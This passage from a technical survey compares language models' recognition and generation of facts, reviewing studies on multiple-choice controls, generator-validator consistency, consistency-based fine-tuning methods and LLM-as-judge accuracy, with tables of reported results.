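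A variant that masked only the lowest-scoring option kept the right answer 91.9% of the time, while removing one of four options at random would keep it 75% of the time. Final accuracy was 68.7%, so in about 23% of questions the model ranked the right answer above at least one distractor but chose another option. Models often have enough information to narrow the options but not enough to pick the answer.

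### When the right answer is missing

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. They applied the change to 13,346 MMLU questions and to 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. These are some of the results for MMLU in English:

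| Model | Original options | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

*On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) interprets the drops as a sign that models match questions to familiar answers instead of reasoning. It reports that recent models trained for reasoning drop substantially less, and that model size does not reliably predict the drop.

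The change affects several abilities at once. A model that can recall the answer can check that it is not listed, without eliminating any options. A model that picks whichever listed name seems most probable will do well on the original questions but badly on the altered ones, which require recognizing that even the best remaining name is a poor answer. The test is therefore useful for finding choices that depend on comparison with weak distractors.

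The score also depends on how readily a model chooses "none of the others." GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so ignorance alone cannot explain its result. The paper notes that this option is common in exams but seldom correct, and a model may have learned to avoid it. A model with the opposite bias, which always chose "none," would score 100%. A fairer test would also add the phrase as a wrong option to other questions and subtract how often the model chose it there, as with the correction for yes/no answers.

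### Partial knowledge and the guessing correction

Suppose a question asks which astronomer discovered Saturn's moon Iapetus, and the options are Giovanni Cassini, William Herschel, William Lassell and Gerard Kuiper. Cassini discovered it in 1671. A model that knows only that the discovery came before 1800 can rule out Lassell and Kuiper, who worked in later centuries, and has a one-in-two chance of guessing right. If it knows that the discoverer was Italian, it can rule out all three wrong options.

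To make such a choice, the model must have learned when the moon was discovered or where its discoverer came from, and must know enough about the astronomers to use that fact. But many people share Cassini's century and nationality, so neither fact connects him specifically to Iapetus. Neither would help the model choose if the distractors were Galileo and other Italian astronomers of the seventeenth century. If the model never learned that Cassini discovered Iapetus, a better cue would not help it produce his name.

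The boundary is not always sharp. A model that knew the discoverer's century, nationality, observatory and other discoveries, which together fit only Cassini, could work out the answer without having stored it as a single fact. The practical difference is whether its knowledge is enough to identify Cassini among everyone it might name, or only among the four people on the list.

Partial knowledge also undermines the correction for guessing. In the earlier example of 30 ungenerated facts with 20 right choices, the estimate of 16.7 recognized facts assumed a one-in-four chance for each guess. If *g* is the actual chance, the number of recognized facts is:

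R = (20 − 30g) / (1 − g)

| Distractors ruled out | Chance of a right guess | Right answers from guessing on all 30 | Estimated recognized facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| One | 1/3 | 10 | 15 |
| Two | 1/2 | 15 | 10 |

If the model can rule out two distractors whenever it does not recognize the answer, the estimate falls to 10, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 18. The evidence that it recognizes any answers also becomes much weaker, because guessing alone would produce 20 or more right answers about 5% of the time instead of two times in a million.

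The model could have reached the observed score of 20 without recognizing any of the facts. If it could rule out all three distractors for 10 of them and two for the other 20, it would be expected to get 10 right by elimination and 10 by guessing.

An examiner could estimate *g* by removing the question and counting how often the model still chooses correctly. If it did so for 12 of the 30 facts, *g* would be 0.4 and the estimate would be 13.3. That estimate could be too low, because the model may have inferred the question for some of the 12 and recognized the answer. It could also be too high, because the test misses partial knowledge that helps only when the question is present. For example, a model cannot use the date of a moon's discovery if it does not know which moon the question is about.

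### Controls for a claim of recognition

To show that a model recognizes a fact, researchers have to make it unlikely that the model chose the right answer without knowing it. The main studies comparing recognition and generation of the same facts each control for some of the ways this can happen.

| Control | What it tests for | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Show the options without the question | Cues in the options | Balepur and colleagues (2024), Balepur and colleagues (2025) and Chandak and colleagues, on standard benchmarks |
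| Ask about events after training, with no web search | Choosing by plausibility | Suzgun and colleagues |
| Match distractors to the answer by type and theme | Elimination by obvious differences | Calderon and colleagues |
| Use false values close to the true one | Approximate knowledge | Davidson and colleagues |
| Take the right answer off the list | Help from the form of the list, or choice by comparison | Wen and colleagues; Sánchez Salido and colleagues |

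None of the studies by Calderon et al., Wen et al. and Davidson et al. uses the model's own wrong answers as distractors, which is the strictest control for answering by elimination.

Repeating the question protects against lucky guesses only if the model has no partial knowledge. In the question about Love and Money's bassist, a model that rules out the two former members of Friends Again has two options left. If it guesses anew each time, it has a 36% chance of being right on more than half of eight tries, compared with less than 3% if it guesses among all four options. Requiring it to pass two phrasings of the question would lower the 36% to about 13%, if its guesses are independent.

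## Studies of whether models agree with their own answers

Researchers can test whether a model agrees with itself by showing it its own answer and recording whether it judges that answer correct. Li and colleagues proposed this measure in 2023 and called it generator-validator consistency. Unlike a test of whether a model recognizes a fact, it does not require an answer key, but it cannot show whether the answer or the verdict is right.

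### Ruling out a validator that always agrees

If consistency is scored by how often a model calls its own answers correct, a model that calls every answer correct will score 100%. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking answers to hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 came close to this, labeling the great majority of answers "Correct" regardless of which model had written them.

Li and colleagues prevent this with two kinds of randomization. For arithmetic, they ask the model for a right answer and a wrong one, then show it one of the two and ask whether it is true or false. Asked for 89541 − 9374, the model might write 80167 as the right answer and 98815 as the wrong one. The model is consistent if it says "True" to the first or "False" to the second.

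For closed-book questions, which the model must answer from memory, they instead randomize the order of two options. For example, when asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, the model might give "Walter" as the correct answer and "John" as a misleading one. It then receives both names, labeled A and B in random order, and is consistent if it chooses the one it gave as correct. With either method, a model that always gives the same verdict or letter scores about 50%.

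Li and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and Alpaca-30B, an open model, in June 2023. The table shows how often each was consistent, in percent.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | 95.3 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Rewriting text in a given style | 94.3 | 92.6 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Arithmetic | 75.6 | 67.7 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Changing one number to reach a target sum | 62.0 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
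| Staying in character when the task conflicts | 52.0 | 79.6 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Harmless replies to harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | 75.8 | 79.1 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

The averages cover five tasks for the OpenAI models and six for Alpaca. GPT-4's average of 75.8% is often far from its score on a single task, and most of its failures were not about facts. On closed-book questions, it agreed with its own answers 95.3% of the time, or 0.91 after correction for chance.

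The closed-book test is fairly easy, however, because the model chooses between its best answer and one it wrote to be wrong. It never has to compare its best answer with its second-best guess. Choosing "Walter" over "John" also doesn't show that the model would answer "Yes" if asked about "Walter" alone.

### Consistency scores of newer models

Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, ran a similar test on facts, using five newer models. Each model wrote two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. It then judged the same statements without seeing its original labels. The table shows how often the verdict matched the label, excluding "I don't know" replies.

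| Model | Films | Novels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 97.4% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 91.5% |

These scores are high partly because the models chose which facts to write about. If a model writes only about famous scenes, its statements will be easy for it to judge, while an examiner's questions may cover more obscure details. For films, Claude Opus 4 agreed with GPT-5's labels 96.8% of the time and with its own 93.4% of the time. This may be because Claude's statements were harder to judge or because more of its labels were wrong.

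*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule, and excluded single facts and named entities. In each test, a model had to produce something with a required property and then judge whether it had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when asked for a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when asked for an invalid one. Mistral Large scored 0.64 on valid examples and −0.44 on invalid ones. On a yes/no test, −0.44 means the model's verdict matched the request only 28% of the time. In the other cases, it either accepted an invalid example as valid or wrote a valid example when asked for an invalid one.

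In another test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answered the new question. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. The standard errors are between 0.16 and 0.21, so the scores are hard to distinguish from chance. The models may have rewritten the question badly, or they may avoid choosing "none of the above", as GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to in the earlier experiment that replaced the right answer.

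### Training on answers that the model confirms

Li and colleagues also devised a way to make models more consistent, called consistency fine-tuning. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions and judges its own answers, with the randomization described above.
2. A program discards every case in which the answer and the verdict conflict.
3. The researchers train the model to make the remaining answers and verdicts more probable.
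4. The trained model produces a new set of answers and verdicts, and the researchers train the original model again on the consistent ones.

Three rounds of training on only the consistent cases, without checking whether the answers were true, raised Alpaca-30B's average consistency from 65.1% to 94.1%. The starting score was higher than the earlier 59.9% because the model could now write out its working on the two arithmetic tasks. Training on all the cases left consistency at 63.4%, so the improvement came from filtering out the inconsistent ones.

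Averaged over the six tasks, generation scores also rose from 64% to 74%, and validation accuracy rose from 80% to 88%. Li and colleagues summarize the gains differently, as 14% or 16% for generation and about 6.5% for validation. Much of the improvement in generation came from the staying-in-character task, where the score rose from 42% to 84%.

On closed-book questions, Alpaca's consistency rose from 79.9% to 96.4%, but the share of correct answers it generated rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%, and its validation accuracy from 65.4% to 69.6%. Training without the filter raised the share of correct generated answers slightly more, to 68.4%.

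The filter can improve accuracy only if answers the model confirms are more often right than answers it rejects. Li and colleagues found that they were, by about 10% on closed-book questions. They add that if one ability is much stronger than the other, the filtered set mostly reflects the stronger one, so only the weaker one improves. If both are poor, neither may improve. For the smaller Alpaca-7B, consistency on style rewriting rose from 61% to 82%, while the quality of its rewrites fell slightly.

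### Comparing scores across all candidate answers

Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) argue that agreement on a model's top answer is too weak a test, because it leaves out other answers to which the model assigns high probability, and a model used as a judge has to assess answers it would not have written. They instead give each candidate answer two scores. One is the log-odds of the answer's first token after the open question, and the other is the log-odds of "Yes" when the model is asked to confirm the answer. They calculate the correlation between the two scores and multiply it by 100, so 100 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

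The correlation counts both the poodle and the olive mismatches from the earlier examples. A test of the top answer would catch the olive mismatch, because "fruit" is the word Gemma-2-2B is most likely to write, but it would miss the poodle mismatch, because the model is unlikely to write "mammal".

A model that gives right answers high scores and wrong answers low scores in both forms will have a high correlation from that split alone. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also calculate the correlation separately for right and wrong answers. On naming an object's category, Gemma-2-2B's correlation was 76.4 overall, but 54.8 among right answers and 45.1 among wrong ones. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions for which they had only right answers, it was 19.4, so Gemma was only slightly more confident in confirming the answers it was more likely to produce.

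Consistency fine-tuning barely raised that figure, to 20.1, although Gemma then accepted 99.9% of its own TriviaQA answers, up from 80.9%. These percentages count plain "Yes" replies, without the randomization that Li and colleagues use. The trained model also accepted 99.9% of the reference answers, so it may simply have learned to reply "Yes".

RankAlign, the training method that Rodriguez and colleagues propose, changes the validator to match the generator. It takes two question-and-answer pairs whose log-probabilities under the generator differ by at least 2.5, which means that one answer is at least 12 times as probable as the other. Let u₁ be the log-probability of "Yes" for the more probable answer and u₂ the log-probability of "Yes" for the less probable one. The training loss is:

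loss = −log σ(β(u₁ − u₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The constant β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference between the two "Yes" scores. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if u₁ is higher by 2, and 2.13 if u₁ is lower by 2. Training therefore makes the model more likely to say "Yes" to answers it was already likely to generate, whether or not those answers are true.

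RankAlign raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points across four tasks and three small models. On the category task, it raised Gemma-2-2B's correlation from 76.4 to 94.2.

### What the higher correlation cost

On some tasks, the training made the model's answers worse. The table shows Gemma-2-2B's results on lexical substitution, which asks for a word that can replace another in a sentence without changing its meaning.

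| Measure | Before | After RankAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all candidates | 58.4 | 76.6 |
| Correlation among right answers | 32.8 | 67.6 |
| How often the validator scores a right word above a wrong one | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| Accuracy of accepting words in the generator's top 100 | 77.7% | 51.1% |
| Mean reciprocal rank of right words | 17.9 | 0.02 |

Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank among all possible tokens, multiplied here by 100. It is 100 if the right answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. A score of 0.02 corresponds to a rank of about 5,000, though the paper's text gives 0.2, which would be about 500. Wrong words also fell in the ranking, so the model had not simply come to prefer them. The correlation could still rise because it depends on how the candidates' scores compare with one another, and right and wrong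 words can both become very improbable.

The loss involves only the probability of "Yes", but generating and validating use the same weights, so training one ability can harm the other. On TriviaQA, the damage varied by model:

| Model | Correlation | Mean reciprocal rank | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.4 → 56.8 | 52.8 → 9.6 | 63.7% → 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.0 → 70.0 | 47.3 → 47.6 | 100% → 5.0% |
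| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.3 → 65.4 | 54.6 → 52.8 | 64.3% → 0% |

The two Llama models could still generate answers but learned to reject nearly all the correct answers. RankAlign rewards putting "Yes" scores in the correct order but does not reward keeping them above "No". A lower cut-off for "Yes" might restore useful verdicts, but the TriviaQA test could not show this because it included no wrong candidate answers.

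Rodriguez and colleagues also tried a version of the loss that compares each "Yes" probability with its value before training. For Gemma on TriviaQA, this brought the mean reciprocal rank back up to 45.4 and raised the correlation further, to 67.5. On lexical substitution, the mean reciprocal rank stayed near zero.

### Training the generator to match the validator

FLORA, the method of Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), instead trains the generator to rank two answers to the same question in the same order as the validator. It adjusts the generator's score for each answer to account for how common that answer is, using either the wrong-answer prompt or the simpler correction described earlier.

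Unlike RankAlign, FLORA uses some answers that the researchers labeled right or wrong. It trains the generator on the right answers and the validator on both kinds, and drops pairs in which the validator's ranking contradicts a label. Its gains therefore reflect the information added by the labels as well as better agreement between the generator and validator. A comparison with training on the labels alone helps separate the two effects.

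The researchers tested FLORA on following writing instructions, completing Python programs, and naming members of categories such as furniture. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of times the generator's corrected score ranks a right answer above a wrong one, and the second is the correlation with the validator. The last column shows results for whichever version of FLORA ranked answers better.

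| Task and model | Before | Labels only | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9b | 78.2 / 35.5 | 74.4 / 29.5 | 74.9 / 29.9 | 85.1 / 62.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3 / 21.5 | 73.1 / 24.1 | 75.4 / 32.8 | 79.6 / 43.3 |
| Programming, Gemma-4-31b | 72.9 / 22.4 | 84.5 / 28.5 | 86.9 / 40.9 | 94.2 / 76.3 |
| Programming, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7 / 30.4 | 94.1 / 56.3 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 88.9 / 68.5 |
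| Categories, Gemma-2-9b | 81.2 / 48.0 | 88.1 / 64.0 | 91.6 / 75.2 | 92.5 / 73.8 |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5 / 42.9 | 82.6 / 48.6 | 88.2 / 70.4 | 88.2 / 69.4 |

FLORA's largest gains are on instructions and programming, where answers are long and can take many forms. The choice of correction matters a great deal on these tasks. With Gemma-2-9b on instructions, the version that prompts for wrong answers reached 60.8%, well below the untrained model.

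Only the category task tests factual knowledge, and FLORA and RankAlign perform about equally on it. Leaving the frequency correction out of FLORA's training reduced its category scores by less than two points. Validator accuracy fell slightly on this task. For Gemma with the version in the table, it fell from 87.1% to 84.6%, a drop within the margin of error.

These results do not show that FLORA helps a model recall facts. The scores in the table are calculated from corrected probabilities, but the model generates its answers from the uncorrected ones. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown any effect on answers under greedy decoding. A test of recall would count how many of the facts that the model could only recognize before training it could produce afterward.

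### Which ability should change

Suppose a model answering an open question gives a wrong city a probability of 0.60 and the right city 0.04. But when asked about each city separately, it accepts the right one and rejects the wrong one.

Training the validator to match the generator would make the model more likely to accept the wrong city, and could stop it from recognizing the fact. Training the generator to match the validator would raise the right city's probability, and might enable the model to recall the fact as well as recognize it. Consistency fine-tuning would discard the question, because the model rejects its own answer. If the model instead generated the right city and then rejected it, training the validator to match would help, while training the generator to match would do harm.

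Whether to move the generator toward the validator or the validator toward the generator therefore depends on which is more accurate for the questions being asked. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested both directions, without a frequency correction. On the category task, Gemma-2-2B's validator scored a right answer above a wrong one 97% of the time, and moving the generator toward it raised the mean reciprocal rank of right answers from 19.4 to 43.1. On TriviaQA, moving the generator toward the validator lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 52.8 to 17.0, and all three models became worse at generating right answers.

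Adjusting the validator usually raised the correlation more than adjusting the generator. The researchers suggest that the generator's probabilities are better calibrated because they come more directly from pretraining, while a model learns to judge answers mainly in later training. That is a reason to trust the generator's confidence, but doing so doesn't help when the generator is confidently wrong.

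Neither recognition nor generation of facts is a reliable guide to the other. In the tests by Davidson and colleagues, most models recognized about as many facts as they generated, once the scores were corrected for chance. When the two abilities are about equally accurate, training one to match the other can improve accuracy only if there is a way to tell which is right on each question. Labels can show this, and so can a model's agreement with its own answers, if the answers it confirms are true more often than those it rejects.

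### Consistent and wrong

The main objection to consistency as a goal is that a model can repeat its mistakes. Alpaca-30B did so after consistency fine-tuning. It still answered 32.5% of the closed-book questions wrongly but contradicted itself on only 3.6%. Even if every contradiction involved a wrong answer, it must have given a wrong answer and then chosen it again on at least 28.9% of the questions. Before training, the same calculation gives at least 13.6%. (It assumes that both scores cover the same questions, and exact-match grading may have marked some right answers wrong.)

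Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often newer models are consistently wrong. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional finance exams and a set of questions about financial tables. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, rewording it or translating it, and made three versions of each change. They measured agreement across these versions, which differs from generator-validator consistency. Many of the questions also require calculation.

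| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | 84.5% | 5.2% |
| **Inconsistent** | 6.8% | 3.5% |

Consistent answers were wrong 5.8% of the time and inconsistent ones 33.7%, so consistency is useful evidence that an answer is right. But because the models were consistent about 90% of the time, 60% of wrong answers were consistent. Discarding the inconsistent answers would lower the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%. In 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

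Asking the other model would not catch all of these errors. Of the 4,264 items both models answered, both were consistently wrong on 159. That number would be about 45 if their errors were independent.

In medicine, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher consistency scores more often repeated mistakes that physicians had identified in answers to realistic clinical cases. The pattern remained after they controlled for scores on ordinary benchmarks. The comparison covered only ten models and one set of mistakes, so it does not show that consistency causes errors. The finance results, by contrast, suggest that a model's consistent answers are more reliable than its inconsistent ones, which can be true even if the most consistent model is not the most accurate.

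## Where validating is no easier than generating

A model that can answer a question should also be able to judge other answers to it, by working out its own answer and accepting a candidate only if the two match. If the question has one right answer, this method judges correctly whenever the model can answer the question, so validating should be at least as accurate as generating. Several studies of models from 2023 and 2024 found validators that were less accurate than this, or that added almost nothing to what the generator could already do.

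### Models compared with people

West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models learn to generate more effectively than they learn to understand, while people usually find generating harder. Their hypothesis is that if a person and a model generate equally well, the person should do better on tests of understanding. This could be true even if the model chooses answers better than it writes them. For example, both might write acceptable answers 80% of the time, while the model picks the right answer from a list 90% of the time and the person 98%.

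In the selective test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote responses for 13 language datasets and also chose the right response from a list, with 500 examples per dataset for each model. Paid workers judged the models' responses and human-written ones, and also took the choosing test. At least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on seven. The datasets cover dialogue, reading comprehension, summarization, commonsense and inference, so the results are weak evidence about recalling names and dates.

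How often GPT-4 chose the right answer depended heavily on the wrong options. It always picked the right summary of a news article when the wrong ones belonged to other articles, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. The researchers created these errors by swapping up to two names or similar details in the article and having GPT-4 summarize the altered text. Since 19% is below chance with five or fewer options, GPT-4 must have favored the flawed summaries. Style may be one reason, since GPT-4 wrote the flawed summaries and people wrote the right ones.

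In the interrogative test, the model writes a text and then answers questions about it. West and colleagues used only texts that people had judged correct, and found that people answered the questions more accurately than the model did. They assumed, but did not test, that people would do even better on their own writing. Some errors in a smaller set of examples are debatable. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that one of them, Bob, had sketched it once. The researchers counted this as wrong, but the story describes only one sketch by Bob.

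The result reversed on tasks with strict rules, such as writing a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word. GPT-4 was often better at checking whether its text followed such rules than at following them. Counting words is a computation, so this reversal fits the earlier distinction between computational and factual gaps.

### GPT-4 as a judge of trivia answers

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested facts directly, using 905 questions from TriviaQA. In December 2023, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM-2 and the open model Vicuna-13b answered the questions, and the researchers graded every answer by hand. The first three models then judged the answers without seeing a reference answer. Each judge wrote its own grading rules and could reply "correct", "partially correct", "incorrect" or "I don't know".

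The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human grade. The last column shows the score a judge would get by giving every answer in a set the same verdict, whichever matches more of the human grades. This score is approximate because the study left out "I don't know" verdicts.

| Answers by | Answers that were right | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-3.5 as judge | PaLM-2 as judge | Same verdict every time |
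|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | – | 78% | 79% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 88% | – | 79% | 79% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 87% | 77% | – | 66% |
| Vicuna-13b | 46% | 64% | 33% | 52% | 54% |

GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly, so it could have scored at least 88% as a judge by answering each question itself and comparing the answers, but it averaged 80%. PaLM-2 was the only judge that scored higher at judging than at answering, with an average of 70% against 66%, but giving the same verdict every time would have averaged 74%.

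GPT-4 also failed to accept about 7.7% of its own right answers, or between 60 and 70 questions. These are generation-only facts if "partially correct" and "I don't know" count as failures to accept. PaLM-2 failed to accept about 4% and GPT-3.5 about 18%, and GPT-3.5's failures included 141 replies of "I don't know". Those replies alone would be about 20% of GPT-3.5's right answers, more than the reported 18%, so the percentages may be shares of all 905 questions.

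Some rejections may have been based more on presentation than on facts. One set of grading rules required an answer to give the requested information "without unnecessary details". Vicuna often followed its answer with unrelated questions. The human graders still accepted these responses when the answer was right, but a judge that applied the rule strictly would reject them.

Oh and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch. GPT-4 accepted 35 of 45 right answers from other models on questions it had answered wrongly. This looks like recognition without recall, because GPT-4 accepted only about 20% of wrong answers on questions it could answer. PaLM-2 accepted 296 of 332 right answers (89%) on questions it had failed, but this is poor evidence of recognition because it also accepted 84% of wrong answers on questions it could answer.

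### Choosing among a model's own answers

A model's score for answering trivia questions is hard to compare with its score for judging answers, because random guessing gives different scores on the two tasks. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, avoid this problem by using the same answers for both. They sample several answers to a question from a model and score one at random, which measures generation. Then they show the model its own answers, four in the published prompts, and score the one it chooses. A model that chose at random would get the same score on both parts, so any higher score on the second must come from its ability to choose.

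The study covered 14 models and used 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, 817 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 1,319 mathematics problems and 160 instruction-following tasks. The table shows some of the results for the two factual tests, in percent. The results for the Flan models come from a further experiment.

| Model | TriviaQA, random answer | TriviaQA, chosen answer | TruthfulQA, random answer | TruthfulQA, chosen answer |
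|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 37.1 | 20.2 | 30.5 | 25.8 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 53.2 | 56.4 | 28.9 | 29.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 58.8 | 55.4 | 61.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.1 | 69.2 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 28.7 | 34.5 | 20.1 | 26.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | 52.7 | 56.9 | 31.3 | 36.1 |

Across the 14 models, choosing lowered the TriviaQA score by an average of one percentage point. Without LLaMA-2 7B, the average is a gain of 0.2 points. The only statistically significant gains on any task were by LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA. The average change was −0.8 points on mathematics and close to zero on the other two tasks.

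Gains can be small even when a model chooses well, because choosing cannot change the score on questions where the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Suppose a model samples four answers per question, and all four are right on 60% of the questions, all four are wrong on 30%, and two are right on the remaining 10%. Choosing at random would score 65% on average, and choosing perfectly would score 70%. A gain of two points over random choice would then be 40% of the possible improvement.

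The Flan models gained more, between four and six points on each factual test. They learned by filling in missing stretches of text, while the other models learned to predict the next token. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-token training may favor generating over choosing, though they note that the Flan models also had different training data. West and colleagues similarly suggest that training rewards a model for reproducing text, and for understanding it only where that helps the model reproduce it.

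*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model gains by filtering its own answers. The model generates 128 answers to each question and judges each one once. The researchers keep the answers it judged better and subtract the original set's accuracy from the filtered set's. They call this difference the generation-verification gap, although it is a narrower measure than the difference between average recognition and recall scores.

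Filtering barely improved accuracy on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. With the better of two cut-offs, accuracy rose by 0.04 points from 13.87% for Qwen-2 1.5B, by 0.79 points from 29.09% for the 7B model, and by 0.28 points from 41.45% for the 72B model. The other cut-off slightly lowered the accuracy of the two larger models. Song and colleagues expected this because they think that a model must have learned a fact to answer a trivia question about it, and that checking the answer draws on the same knowledge.

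The verdicts may still have contained information despite this result. The measure compares answers to the same question, so it gives a model no credit for verdicts that separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. The verdict here was also based on the probability of the word "Correct", which was less reliable than written-out reasoning in the mathematics tests. On four-by-four sudokus, checking and filtering answers raised the 72B model's accuracy by 17 points, from 8.8%. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, although a sudoku is far easier to check than to solve.

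### Who supplies the wrong answers

These results seem to conflict with studies that find validation easier, such as the training experiments in which models learned to verify new facts before they could generate them. Differences in where the wrong answers come from explain much of the conflict.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 60% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and that for a second question the percentages are reversed. If the model answers each question once, it will be right 50% of the time on average. If it instead chooses between the two answers by picking the one to which it assigns the higher probability, it will get the first question right and the second wrong, which is also 50%. But if an experimenter replaces each wrong answer with one that the model would give only 1% of the time, the model will choose correctly on both questions.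 Its score rises to 100% even though its knowledge hasn't changed, as in the treaty example.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with real models on TriviaQA. When they replaced the models' wrong answers with the right answers to unrelated questions, the models were much better at choosing answers than at generating them. GPT-4's results on West and colleagues' article summaries show the same sensitivity to the wrong options.

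A model may also be especially lenient toward its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge the same wrong answers to medical questions about images, without revealing which of the six had produced each answer. Some judges were more lenient than others and some models made more convincing errors, so the analysis adjusted for both. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still higher when the judge had produced it.

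Davidson and colleagues distinguish between a model checking a user's proposed answer and a model checking its own samples. Their experiments mainly concern the first case, while Jiang and colleagues and Song and colleagues studied the second, so both sets of results can be right.

Wrong answers chosen by an experimenter, rather than sampled from the model, can also be hard to reject. Davidson and colleagues asked newer models whether a song had held a certain rank on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart, in a given week. The models were less likely to reject a song that held that rank a week earlier or later than a random song from the top 10. This difference faded as the distance grew to five weeks. Wrong answers are hard to reject when they are plausible to the model, and sampling from the model is one way to get plausible ones.

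This explains why choosing and filtering add so little on factual questions. It also helps explain why, after correction for chance, recognition and generation were about equal in the newer models that Davidson and colleagues tested, since many of the false values were close to the true ones. But it cannot explain why GPT-4 rejects its own right answers, because a judge relying on the same probabilities would usually accept an answer that the model produces readily.

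### Other causes of false rejection

A model's general readiness to say yes affects how many generation-only facts a test finds. Oh and colleagues counted each judge's errors on questions that the judge had itself answered correctly:

| Judge | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 356 of 1,658 (21%) | 118 of 578 (20%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 228 of 1,589 (14%) | 221 of 323 (68%) |
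| PaLM-2 | 150 of 1,600 (9%) | 262 of 313 (84%) |

PaLM-2 rejected the fewest right answers because it accepted nearly everything. GPT-4 made more of these errors but was the best judge overall.

The effect on the count can be large. Suppose a model recognizes 70% of the facts it generates and guesses when judging the rest. It will reject 3% of its right answers if it guesses "Yes" 90% of the time, but 27% if it guesses "Yes" only 10% of the time.

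This bias also varies with settings. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort increased the bias toward yes in the GPT 5.4 models and reduced it in the Gemini 3 models, without meaningfully changing their overall accuracy as validators. Changing a setting could therefore add or remove generation-only facts without making the model any better at telling true answers from false ones.

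When a model chooses from a list, the order of the answers can affect its choice. Song and colleagues had models compare two answers at a time and found a mild bias toward the first, which the models preferred with an average probability of 0.56. Jiang and colleagues found that reordering the answers made little difference to their results.

Small models may also fail to return a valid choice. LLaMA-2 7B failed to do so on 25.8% of TriviaQA questions, and Jiang and colleagues scored each invalid reply as the worst answer on its list. If the model's answers to those questions were as accurate as its answers overall, scoring a randomly chosen answer instead would have added at most about 10 points (25.8% of 37.1%). That is more than half of the 17-point drop, but the model would still have scored below a random choice. Asking it to copy out its chosen answer instead of giving a number raised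 its score from 20.2% to 29.3%, although slightly more of its replies were invalid.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, show that removing the list can help one model and hurt another. They gave three small models descriptions of 60 patients and asked how urgently each patient needed care, on four levels from staying at home to going to an emergency department. This is a test of judgement, not recall, and half the cases had two acceptable answers. With symptoms in everyday language, answering in free text instead of choosing a letter changed accuracy as follows:

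| Model | Change with free text | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +16.7 points | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −10.0 points | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.7 points | 0.45 |

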